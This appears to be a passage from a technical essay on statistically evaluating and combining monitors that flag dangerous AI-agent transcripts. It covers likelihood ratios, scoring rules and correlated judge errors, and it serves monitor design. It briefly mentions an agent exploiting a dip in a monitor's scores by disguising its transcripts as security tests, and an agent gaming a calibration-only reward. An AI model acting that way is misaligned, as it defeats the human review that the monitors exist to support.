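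Weighting the two groups equally makes each dangerous transcript count 999 times as much as each safe one. With only 100 dangerous transcripts, a monitor that assigns a ratio of one in a million to one of them adds 0.1 to its C<sub>llr</sub>. If it assigns a ratio of zero, its C<sub>llr</sub> becomes infinite. A developer will therefore want to limit how extreme the ratios can be, at least until there are enough dangerous cases to support more extreme ones.

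A C<sub>llr</sub> of 0 means a system is perfect and 1 means it is uninformative, but there is little guidance on what else counts as a good value. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated forensic systems and found that 80 reported C<sub>llr</sub>. Even within speaker recognition, the best results on different datasets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. The review attributes much of this variation to the datasets, so a developer should compare monitors on the same transcripts.

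A high C<sub>llr</sub> can mean that a monitor has little information or that it overstates or understates the information it has. An analyst can separate these causes by remapping the reported ratios to minimize C<sub>llr</sub> while keeping their order. If the informative monitor reported 9 for its alarms, remapping would bring its C<sub>llr</sub> back from 0.33 to 0.28. For the random monitor, remapping would only lower C<sub>llr</sub> from 1.23 to 1, because its alarms carry no information.

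The developer can also check a monitor's calibration using only safe transcripts, which are plentiful. Turing found that the average ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1, and van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive the same condition for a calibrated system. The informative monitor reports a ratio of 90 on 1% of safe transcripts and 0.10 on the other 99%, which averages 1. The random monitor averages 9.9, so the developer can see that it overstates the evidence. A monitor that always reports 1 would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a monitor is useful.

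### Correcting for the training mix

Adding dangerous cases to a training set distorts the probabilities that a monitor learns to report. If half of the training transcripts are dangerous, the initial odds in training are 1 to 1, and the monitor will learn to report 98.9% for an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90. That is correct for the training data, but the correct figure in deployment is 8.3%.

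The correction is to divide out the old initial odds and multiply by the new ones:

$$\text{deployed odds} = \text{reported odds} \times \frac{\text{initial odds in deployment}}{\text{initial odds in training}}$$

For a monitor trained on half dangerous cases and deployed at 1 in 1,000, this means dividing the reported odds by 999.

| Probability reported after training | Likelihood ratio | Probability in deployment |
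|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9% |
| 98.9% | 90 | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 50% |

Small differences near the top of the training scale become large in deployment. Reports of 99% and 99.9% on the training scale correspond to deployment probabilities of 9% and 50%. A monitor therefore has to be accurate at the top end of its scale, and a developer who rounds its reports to the nearest per cent loses much of the information reviewers need.

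The arithmetic corrects for a change in the proportion of dangerous cases, but not for a change in what the cases look like. If the training set's safe examples are unusually easy, the monitor's real false-alarm rate will be higher than the rate measured on them, and its likelihood ratios will be too large. The developer also needs an estimate of the base rate. If the true rate is half the estimate, the corrected probability for a rare danger will be about twice what it should be.

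### Using a cheap monitor to decide when to run a costly one

The likelihood ratio of a monitor's report is the share of dangerous transcripts that produce that report divided by the share of safe transcripts that do. If only a limited number of false alarms is acceptable, a developer catches the largest share of dangerous transcripts by flagging those with the highest ratios first, because they add the most detections per false alarm. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics.

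The highest suspicion score may not have the highest likelihood ratio. Suppose 20 dangerous transcripts and 500 safe ones, many of them legitimate security tests, get a score of 9 from a monitor, while 30 dangerous transcripts and 200 safe ones get a 7. If reviewers can tolerate 500 false alarms, flagging only the 9s finds 20 dangerous transcripts, while flagging all of the 7s and a random 60% of the 9s finds about 42.

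This ordering is only as accurate as the estimated ratios. A dip in the ratio at score 9 might be an accident of a small training set, and an agent that learned of the dip could make its transcripts look like security tests. A cautious developer may prefer to smooth the estimates until a higher score never makes review less likely, and accept a slightly lower detection rate on past data.

A developer can also use the lemma to decide when an expensive monitor is worth running. Suppose a cheap probe sorts transcripts into three bands, and the informative monitor, which costs much more to run, makes its mistakes independently of the probe. The developer reviews a transcript when the combined likelihood ratio exceeds about 10.

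| Probe's result | Share of dangerous | Share of safe | Ratio from probe | Ratio if the costly monitor is silent | Ratio if it raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54% | 0.2% | 270 | 27 | 24,300 |
| Middle | 40% | 9.8% | 4.1 | 0.4 | 367 |
| Low | 6% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.007 | 6 |

Transcripts in the high band are worth reviewing even if the costly monitor raises no alarm, and those in the low band aren't worth reviewing even if it does. The costly monitor can change the decision only in the middle band, so the developer should run it only there, on about 9,800 transcripts instead of 100,000. The combined system finds 90 dangerous transcripts, as many as the costly monitor would find if run on all 100,000, and raises about 298 false alarms instead of 999.

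Real probes produce a continuous score, so the developer has to choose the cut-offs between bands. With two or three monitors, a computer can try many combinations of cut-offs on labelled transcripts and keep the one that catches the largest share of dangerous transcripts within the budget. Safe transcripts account for nearly all the running cost because there are so many of them.

### Evidence that builds up along a transcript

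A monitor that checks each step an agent takes has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a safe transcript has 200 steps and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor will flag about 87% of such transcripts at least once.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. After each step, the monitor divides the probability of seeing all the scores so far in a dangerous transcript by the probability of seeing them in a safe one. On safe transcripts, this ratio still averages 1 at every step. That makes it an e-value for the hypothesis that the transcript is safe, meaning a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α on a safe transcript is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 100, it will flag at most 1% of safe transcripts, however long they are.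 In the same way, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) use this method in *E-valuator* to predict, while an agent is working, whether its final answer will be wrong. Because the true ratio is unknown, they train a classifier at each step to predict failure from the scores so far, then divide out the proportion of failures in the training data. Errors in the estimated ratio can break the guarantee, so they record the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs and choose a threshold that few of those runs exceeded.

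Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many of these runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the developer needs at least 299 runs without a false alarm. In the running example, half of the alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes at least about 3,300 such runs, more than three times the number of reviewed benign runs in METR's MALT dataset.

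On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set a false-alarm limit of 40%. Their method caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. The unmodified scores caught 84%, but with a false-alarm rate of 60%. A threshold on the latest score alone, calibrated the same way, caught only 36%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found much less advantage in keeping a running ratio. In tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, a calibrated threshold on the latest score was competitive with E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier. One version of E-valuator also exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the mathematics problems. Earlier scores mattered more in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news summary of the work,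 E-valuator caught 54% of the harmful conversations at a 20% false-alarm limit and the simple threshold caught 32%, though the threshold raised its alarms about twice as early.

Both methods depend on the quality of the underlying scores, and neither set of results shows how the methods would perform when danger is rare. A false-alarm rate of 31% would mean about 31,000 false alarms in the running example.

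Accumulated evidence can also favor the wrong conclusion. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) recalls another of Turing's results. If weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of the expected total. If a dangerous transcript provides 20 decibans on average, the standard deviation is about 13, and around one dangerous transcript in 15 will look more like a safe one.

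### Monitors that share errors

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two monitors' alarms is valid only if the monitors' reports are independent among dangerous transcripts and also among safe ones. If so, two alarms with a ratio of 90 each have a combined ratio of 8,100, which raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 89%. In general, the second alarm's ratio has to be calculated given the first alarm. Good points out that using the same evidence twice adds nothing, because the second use has a ratio of 1. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, the probability therefore stays at 8.3%, the same as after one alarm.

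Language models often make the same errors even when different companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two answers was better, and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The correlation among Google's Gemini models was almost the same, at 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing both monitors with better ones may therefore make their agreement less informative than it appears.

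If the two monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.42 on both dangerous and safe transcripts, both monitors would flag about 85 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, but also about 425 safe ones instead of the ten expected under independence. Their joint alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 200, and the probability of danger would be 17% instead of the 89% expected under independence. The second alarm would multiply the odds of danger by only 2.2.

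Using a different kind of model doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make judgements, and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors. Passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* is slightly more encouraging. It found that leading models and openly downloadable ones shared fewer errors with each other than with others in their own group.

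A developer can measure the overlap between two monitors by running the second on transcripts that the first has flagged and reviewers have already checked. The likelihood ratio is the fraction of true alarms that the second monitor also flags, divided by the fraction of false alarms that it also flags. A second alarm should multiply the odds that the first is true by this ratio. False alarms are plentiful, so the main uncertainty in the ratio comes from the small number of true alarms.

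## What the Brier score and the log score reward when danger is rare

To train a monitor to report the probability of danger, the developer needs a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the monitor reports its actual estimate.

The most obvious scoring rule, which gives the monitor the probability it assigned to what happened, isn't proper. Under this rule, a report of 8% scores 0.08 if the transcript is dangerous and 0.92 if it is safe. If the monitor believes the probability of danger is *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). When *q* is below one half, this rises as *p* falls, so the best report is zero. At a base rate of 0.1%, training would teach the monitor to report zero for nearly every transcript, including most of those people ought to read.

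### Why both scores reward honesty

Let *y* be 1 if the transcript is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. The two standard proper rules are

$$\text{Brier reward} = -(p-y)^2$$

$$\text{log reward} = \begin{cases}\ln p & \text{if dangerous}\\ \ln(1-p) & \text{if safe}\end{cases}$$

The Brier score and the log score both have a maximum of zero, for a report that is certain and right. A report of an 8% chance of danger on a dangerous transcript scores −0.85 under the Brier score and −2.5 under the log score.

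Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that they had no reason to game. His score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice as large as the version used here. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952.

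The proof for the Brier score is one line of algebra. A monitor that believes *q* and reports *p* expects to earn

$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -q(1-q)-(p-q)^2$$

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and negative otherwise, so misreporting lowers the expected score by the squared difference between report and belief.

Under the log score the monitor expects *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The derivative with respect to *p* is (*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once it is above, so the peak is again at *p* = *q*. The expected loss from misreporting is

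$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Both losses are examples of a Bregman divergence, which Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, defines through a convex function. An honest monitor's expected reward, plotted against its belief, is a curve that bends upwards. A monitor that reports *p* gets the expected reward on the tangent to the curve at *p*, which lies below the curve everywhere else. The more sharply the curve bends, the more a small error reduces the expected reward. The Brier curve has a curvature of 2 at every probability. The log curve has a curvature of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. A small error of a given size therefore loses about 250 times as much reward at 0.1% as at 50% under the log score, and the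 same amount at both under the Brier score.

### Wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose the true probability of danger is 1%. One monitor outputs 10% and another outputs 0.1%, so each is wrong by a factor of ten. Both can expect a larger penalty than a monitor that outputs 1%. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty is 100 times as large for the 10% monitor as for the 0.1% monitor, because the score squares their errors of 9 and 0.9 percentage points. Under the log score, it is about five times as large.

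| Report when the truth is 1% | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If one transcript in a hundred is dangerous, reporting a probability of zero raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0001 compared with reporting the true 1%, and reporting 2% raises it by the same amount. Under the log score, the expected penalty for reporting zero is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and some of the transcripts are dangerous.

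The log score also penalizes overstating the danger more than understating it by the same factor. The monitor that reports 10% is too high by a factor of 10. To receive the same penalty, a monitor would have to report about 0.0003%, too low by a factor of more than 3,000. Overstatement adds a small penalty on each of the 99% of transcripts that are safe, while understatement adds a penalty only on the 1% that are dangerous.

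Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it over-encourages forecasts at or near zero. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above a forecast of 1 in 400, although Jewson considers 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt at a very small probability and zero a failure.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) show in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, for any event with a true probability below one half, reporting zero gets a better expected Brier score than reporting more than twice the true probability. They compared the Brier and log scores at a true probability of 0.1%, roughly what forecasters had estimated for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. For a system that broadcasts alarms when a probability crosses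 a threshold, they suggest that the log score may be the right choice because overconfidence could put lives at risk.

The Brier score is still proper in these cases, because an honest report of 1 in 1,000 would beat both of Jewson's forecasts. The objection concerns forecasters who are wrong, but every real monitor is wrong to some degree, and *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that proper scores need not rank imperfect forecasters in the same order. Machete (2011) found that when two forecasts have errors of the same size, the Brier score consistently rates them equally, while the log score rates the less confident one higher. In the table, the log score ranks the report of 2% above the report of zero.

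Some forecasters prefer to over-forecast rare events. According to a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, this may be justified when a miss could have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, but squared-error scores penalise it harshly. For a monitor that reports probabilities, the better way to be cautious is to report them honestly and lower the threshold for acting on them, because an inflated probability misleads everyone who uses a different threshold.

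### Scoring the monitors in the running example

Suppose the informative monitor honestly reports 8.3% for each of its 1,089 alarms and 0.01% for every other transcript. The noisy contrarian reports 8.3% for a random 10% of transcripts and 0.1% for the rest. The natural baseline is a monitor that reports the base rate, 0.1%, for every transcript.

| Monitor | Total Brier reward | Change from baseline | Total log reward | Change from baseline |
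|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% (baseline) | −99.9 | | −790.7 | |
| Always 0% | −100.0 | −0.1% | minus infinity | |
| Informative | −92.6 | +7% | −412.6 | +48% |
| Noisy contrarian | −166.6 | −67% | −1,598.3 | −102% |

Both rules rank the monitors correctly. Under the Brier score, though, the contrarian loses about nine times as much as the informative monitor gains, compared with only about twice as much under the log score. Both rules penalize noise, but the Brier score provides little incentive to raise an alarm.

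The difference comes from how the two scores weigh right alarms against false ones. Under the Brier score, each right alarm scores 0.156 more than the baseline report would have, and each false alarm scores 0.0068 less. The 90 right alarms therefore gain 14.1 points, and the 999 false ones lose 6.8, nearly half of that gain. Under the log score, the right alarms gain 397 points and the false ones lose 85, about a fifth of the gain.

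A monitor also has less room to overstate risk under the Brier score. Suppose it raises the same 1,089 alarms but reports too high a probability for them. Under the Brier score, if that probability is above about 16%, the monitor would have scored better on those transcripts by reporting the base rate. Under the log score, the threshold is about 42%. A monitor still learning how strongly its evidence indicates danger could easily report an 8% risk as 20%, and training with the Brier score would then teach it to stop raising those alarms before it had learned to report the right probability.

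The informative monitor gains 378 points under the log score, 66 of them for reporting that the unflagged transcripts are safer than average. Under the Brier score, that report accounts for 0.08 of the 7.3 points gained. A monitor that reports zero for every transcript gives reviewers no information, yet its total Brier reward is only a tenth of a point below the baseline.

The developer can't fix this by multiplying the Brier reward by 50. A proper score stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024), but all the gains and losses grow by the same factor, so the nine-to-one ratio doesn't change.

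A gain of 7% is also a poor measure of how useful the monitor is. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists as a misconception the belief that a model is useless if its Brier score is close to that of a constant forecast. Even a model that predicts every true risk exactly can score close to the constant forecast when those risks lie near the average. The informative monitor still spares reviewers nearly all of the reading that a random search would take.

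Comparing Brier scores across datasets is misleading for the same reason. In Hoessly's simulations, a model with perfect predictions had a median Brier loss of 0.168 on one set of medical risks. On another set, where the event was easier to predict, a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a loss of 0.064. If a company's agents rarely misbehave, almost any monitor that rarely raises an alarm will have a low Brier loss.

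Under either rule, it takes a good number of dangerous cases to tell two monitors apart. Serafini and colleagues compared constant forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% on 10,000 cases, using confidence intervals for the difference in score. The intervals favoured the higher forecast only when more than 12 events occurred. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would be ten events on average, and more than 12 only about one time in five.

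### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Like a high C<sub>llr</sub>, a low Brier reward can reflect poor evidence or poor reporting of it. Murphy, the historian of Finley's tornado forecasts, separated the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the transcripts by the probability reported. If group *k* contains a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of all transcripts, the monitor reported *p<sub>k</sub>* for them, and a share *o<sub>k</sub>* turned out to be dangerous, then with base rate *b* the average Brier reward is

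$$-\,b(1-b)\;-\;\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2\;+\;\sum_k w_k(o_k-b)^2$$

The term *b*(1 − *b*) is the uncertainty, which depends on the transcripts, so no monitor can change it. The next sum is the calibration error, the gap between the monitor's reports and what happened. The last sum is the resolution, which is large when the monitor's reports separate riskier transcripts from safer ones.

Every monitor in the running example loses 99.90 points in total to uncertainty. The informative monitor has no calibration error and gains 7.34 points from resolution. The contrarian has a calibration error of 66.66 points. It has no resolution because its 8.3% group is exactly as dangerous as the rest.

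Separating resolution from calibration error matters most when a monitor has good evidence but reports it badly. Suppose the informative monitor reports a 50% probability of danger for each of its alarms. Its resolution is still 7.34, but its calibration error is 189.69, and its total Brier reward falls to −282.25, well below the contrarian's. A developer who looked only at the total would discard the better monitor. Once reviewers find that 8.3% of the alarms are right, the developer can replace every 50% with 8.3% and recover everything lost to calibration error. The same correction would only raise the contrarian to the baseline. Under the log score, the overstated probabilities leave the informative monitor about 8% below the baseline but still far above the contrarian.

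In the 85 rain forecasts Brier studied, it rained only about half the time when forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, but it rained more often the higher the forecast. He suggested that the forecasters adjust their scale. He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives a very high or very low probability.

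The baseline monitor in the running example illustrates his point. It is perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of the transcripts it scores at 0.1% are dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone choose which transcripts to read. A reward for calibration alone would score it as highly as the informative monitor, and an agent that could choose its own cases would have even more ways to earn such a reward.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score and shows that a forecaster with better information has higher resolution under all of them. The log version replaces each squared gap with a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the log score, uncertainty is 790.7 points and the informative monitor's resolution is 378.

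The way a developer groups a monitor's reports can hide poor calibration. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate, from the first few steps of a language model's answer, the probability that the full answer will be unsafe. To get a target for each case, they let the model finish its answer 16 times and had a judge model count the unsafe endings. They trained the monitor on log loss and evaluated it with the Brier score and a calibration error that sorts reports into ten equal bands. On one dataset, its Brier loss was 0.014, against 0.115 for the best competing monitor, and its calibration error was 0.025, against 0.098.

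Those methods suit fairly common dangers, such as, presumably, unsafe answers to harmful prompts. When danger is rare, every report from both the informative monitor and the contrarian would fall in the band from 0% to 10%. The contrarian's reports average 0.9% and the true risk is 0.1%, so its calibration error would be 0.008, which would look excellent. Sampling 16 endings would also fail, because a case with a 0.1% risk would show no unsafe ending 98% of the time. For rare dangers, the developer should set the bands on a logarithmic scale, such as 0.01% to 0.1% and 0.1% to 1%.

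### The dispute over tiny probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance and a forecaster reports zero, the expected loss is infinite, though zero is close enough for almost any purpose. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) describes the condition Selten wanted a score to meet, called neutrality. The loss from reporting *p* when the truth is *q* should equal the loss from reporting *q* when the truth is *p*. Selten proved that only squared error satisfies this condition.

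It isn't obvious that a safety monitor's score should treat underestimates and overestimates of danger equally. Reporting 0.1% when the truth is 1% may leave a dangerous transcript unread, while reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The log score at least penalizes the first mistake more heavily, at 0.014 versus 0.007.

The objection that the log score is too sensitive is strong when a monitor reports a probability of exactly zero, but much weaker when the probability is only close to zero. Suppose the informative monitor reports one in a million for its unflagged transcripts, when about one in 10,000 of them is dangerous. Its ten misses are penalized more heavily, but its improvement over the baseline falls only from 48% to 43%. It would have to report less than one in 10<sup>20</sup> to lose its whole advantage. If it reports exactly zero, a single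 miss gives it the worst possible score, however well it did on everything else. Wrong labels make the problem worse, since a safe transcript marked as dangerous can incur the same penalty.

The log score is unbounded, which also causes technical difficulties. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves upper limits on an AI safety judge's error on new cases from the same source. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so it applies to the Brier score but not the log score. Even with the Brier score, the limit would have to be very tight to be useful for a rare danger. In the running example, a monitor that always reports zero has a Brier loss of 0.001, so a guarantee that the loss is below 0.01 wouldn't rule out such a monitor.

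Benedetti argued for the log score in weather forecasting. On this view, a score should add up across forecasts, depend only on the probability given to what was observed, and be strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report gets the best expected score. The log score is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Benedetti treats the Brier score as an approximation to it for yes-or-no events. The approximation is good near even odds, where a small error adds about twice the squared gap between the reported and true probabilities to the expected log loss. At a true probability of 0.1%, a small error adds about 500 times the squared gap, so the approximation fails for the rare events that monitors are meant to detect.

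These conditions support the log score less strongly for monitors than for weather forecasts with several categories. Bickel explains that requiring a score to depend only on the probability given to what happened singles out the log score only when there are more than two possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, a monitor that gives danger 8% must give safety 92%, so its Brier reward also depends only on the probability given to what happened.

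A better reason to use the log score is its connection to evidence. The difference between two monitors' total log rewards is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each monitor's forecasts made the actual outcomes. The informative monitor's lead of 378 over the baseline is about 1,640 decibans, a unit Turing used for evidence. The log score can also be understood through gambling. If a gambler divides all their money between "dangerous" and "safe" in proportion to a monitor's probabilities, at fixed odds, the logarithm of their wealth rises and falls with the monitor's log reward. If the monitor reports a zero probability of danger, the gambler bets everything on "safe" and loses it all if the transcript is dangerous.

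The Brier score and the log score differ most at very small probabilities, such as 0.1%. In many settings the choice between them hardly matters. Bickel examined multiple-choice exams in which 1,030 Stanford students gave a probability to each of four answers. The two scores ranked the students in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.991. Exam questions, however, seldom call for probabilities as small as 0.1%.

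*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the log score for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. For a single transcript, a developer probably doesn't care whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million, since nobody will read it either way. Across the 98,911 unflagged transcripts, however, the first risk means about ten missed dangerous cases, while the second means almost certainly none.

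### Capping the log score

Most developers who train on the log score cap its penalty, because a single infinite loss would make training impossible. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), for example, uses a clipped log reward to train a language model to state its confidence from zero to ten. How the developer applies the cap determines whether the score still rewards honest probabilities near zero.

One method sets a floor on the probability that the monitor gave to what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training agents to forecast events, shows that with a floor of 0.001 the score is no longer proper. For a transcript with a 0.1% risk, a report of zero and an honest report of 0.1% both score ln 0.001, or −6.9, if the transcript is dangerous, because the floor raises the zero to 0.001. If it is safe, the report of zero scores 0 and the honest report scores −0.001. Reporting zero therefore never scores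 worse than the honest report, and it scores slightly better in the 99.9% of cases where the transcript is safe.

In the running example, this reverses the ranking at the bottom of the table. The monitor that always reports zero now has a total reward of −690.8, about 13% better than the baseline's −790.7. Even for some risks above the floor, reporting zero has a higher expected reward than reporting honestly. This happens up to a believed risk of about 2.7 times the floor, or 0.27% here. Above that point, the honest report again has the highest expected reward. A developer who reads every transcript with more than a 1% risk would still get honest reports near that threshold, but couldn't use lower reports to estimate how many dangerous transcripts the monitor had missed.

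A safer method changes the report before scoring it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) limits reports to between one in a million and 999,999 in a million, then applies the ordinary log score. A report of zero counts as one in a million on dangerous and safe transcripts alike, so it no longer earns a bonus on the safe ones. When a monitor's estimate of the risk lies within the limits, reporting that estimate is still the only way to get the best expected score. When the estimate is below one in a million, every report from zero up to that limit earns the same reward, so the monitor has no incentive either to report the estimate precisely or to misreport it. The largest possible penalty is 13.8.

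The developer still has to choose the limit, and a high one discards information. With a lower limit of 0.1%, the informative monitor's reports of 0.01% would count as 0.1%, and it would lose the 66 points it earned for identifying safer transcripts. A limit of 0.001% would leave all its reports unchanged and cap the penalty at 11.5. The reporting scale can also impose a limit. If a monitor can choose only whole numbers from zero to ten, the lowest risk it can report above zero is 10%, which is higher than the informative monitor's 8.3%.

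## Fitting the score to low alarm thresholds and to effort

The Brier and log scores are each a weighted sum of penalties for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a reviewer reads every transcript whose reported risk is above some threshold *c*, and the monitor receives a penalty of *c* for each false alarm and 1 − *c* for each miss. Flagging a transcript then lowers the expected penalty exactly when its risk is above *c*. Adding up these penalties over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with some weight on each, gives a proper score. Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces an earlier version of the result to 1966.

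### How the two scores weight the thresholds

If a monitor reports a risk *p* for a safe transcript, every threshold below *p* produces a false alarm. If the transcript is dangerous, every threshold above *p* produces a miss. With a weight *w*(*c*) on each threshold, the total charge is

$$\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if safe,} \qquad \int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc \ \text{ if dangerous}$$

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows that a constant weight of 2 makes these charges *p*² and (1 − *p*)², the Brier penalties. The log score comes from the weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 1.

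The Brier score therefore gives only 1% of its weight to thresholds below 1%. It gives 0.9% to thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, and 52% to those between 24% and 76%. The log score gives these last two ranges equal weight. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the log score's total weight is infinite, so the weight of a range can't be expressed as a percentage of the total.

AUROC, the ranking measure common in tests of monitors, also averages over thresholds. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits the statistician David Hand with showing this for calibrated classifiers and calls the implied weighting undesirable. Flores and colleagues explain that the thresholds follow the model's scores, so those scores determine how much a miss matters. For the informative monitor, 99% of the weight would fall on a threshold of 0.01%, at which reviewers would accept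 reading 10,000 transcripts to find one dangerous one.

### A score for thresholds between 0.1% and 5%

A developer may not know the exact threshold for review but can often give a range. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with criminal sentencing, where Blackstone's maxim implies that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Benjamin Franklin put the ratio at 100, and the median answer in a survey of US law students was five. For a monitor, a range of 0.1% to 5% means that the most transcripts the developer would have people read to find one dangerous one is between 20 and 1,000.

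The developer can put all the weight on that range. Flores and colleagues show that this takes very little computation. Move any report outside the range to its nearest end, apply the ordinary score, and subtract what a perfect report would have scored after the same adjustment. For a range from *l* to *u* and an adjusted report *p̃*, the bounded log score is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases}\ln(\tilde p/u) & \text{if dangerous}\\ \ln\dfrac{1-\tilde p}{1-l} & \text{if safe}\end{cases}$$

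With a range of 0.1% to 5%, the largest penalty is 3.9 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm. The bounded Brier score works in the same way. (The published theorem for it omits a factor of two that appears in its proof, but this doesn't affect any ranking.)

The table gives each monitor's change from the baseline of always reporting 0.1%.

| Monitor | Brier | Brier, 0.1–5% | Log | Log, 0.1–5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
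| Informative | +7% | +64% | +48% | +77% |
| Noisy contrarian | −67% | −251% | −102% | −118% |
| Always 0% | −0.1% | 0% | minus infinity | 0% |

The Brier score is weak on rare danger mostly because of the thresholds it covers. When the Brier and log scores cover the same range of thresholds, the informative monitor gains nearly the same amount under each. But the bounded log score puts 58% of its weight on thresholds below 1%, compared with 18% for the bounded Brier score, so the log score suits a developer who would rather read too much than too little.

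*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) instead uses a smooth curve of weights that peaks near the threshold clinicians consider most relevant. Flores and colleagues object that experts would also have to say how widely the weight should spread around the peak, which is harder than naming two limits.

Few researchers use any of these scores to evaluate classifiers. In the survey by Flores and colleagues, the Brier score and log loss each appeared in fewer than 15% of the relevant papers. More than half of those at ICML and FAccT reported accuracy, and 78.8% of those at CHIL, a health conference, reported AUROC. Flores and colleagues partly blame software, because most libraries can't restrict a score to a range of thresholds. They released a package that can.

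### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually handle the choice of threshold with decision curve analysis, which plots a test's net benefit at each threshold *c*. Net benefit is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, with each false alarm counting as *c*/(1 − *c*) of a correct one. In the running example, the unit of net benefit is one dangerous transcript found.

| Threshold | Review nothing | Noisy contrarian | Informative | Review everything |
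|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | −91 | 80 | −909 |
| 5% | 0 | −516 | 37 | −5,158 |

The curve shows a developer where a monitor stops being useful. For the informative monitor this is at 8.3%, the precision of its alarms.

Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that net benefit, unlike the Brier score, reflects the clinical value of a test. In their example, the Brier score was better for a highly specific test, which rarely raises false alarms, than for a highly sensitive one, which rarely misses a case. At a 5% threshold, the sensitive test had the greater net benefit, 0.17 against 0.10. Flores and colleagues reran the example with a Brier score limited to thresholds between 5% and 20%, and the ranking almost matched the ranking by net benefit at 5%. It differed only for treating every patient as positive, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

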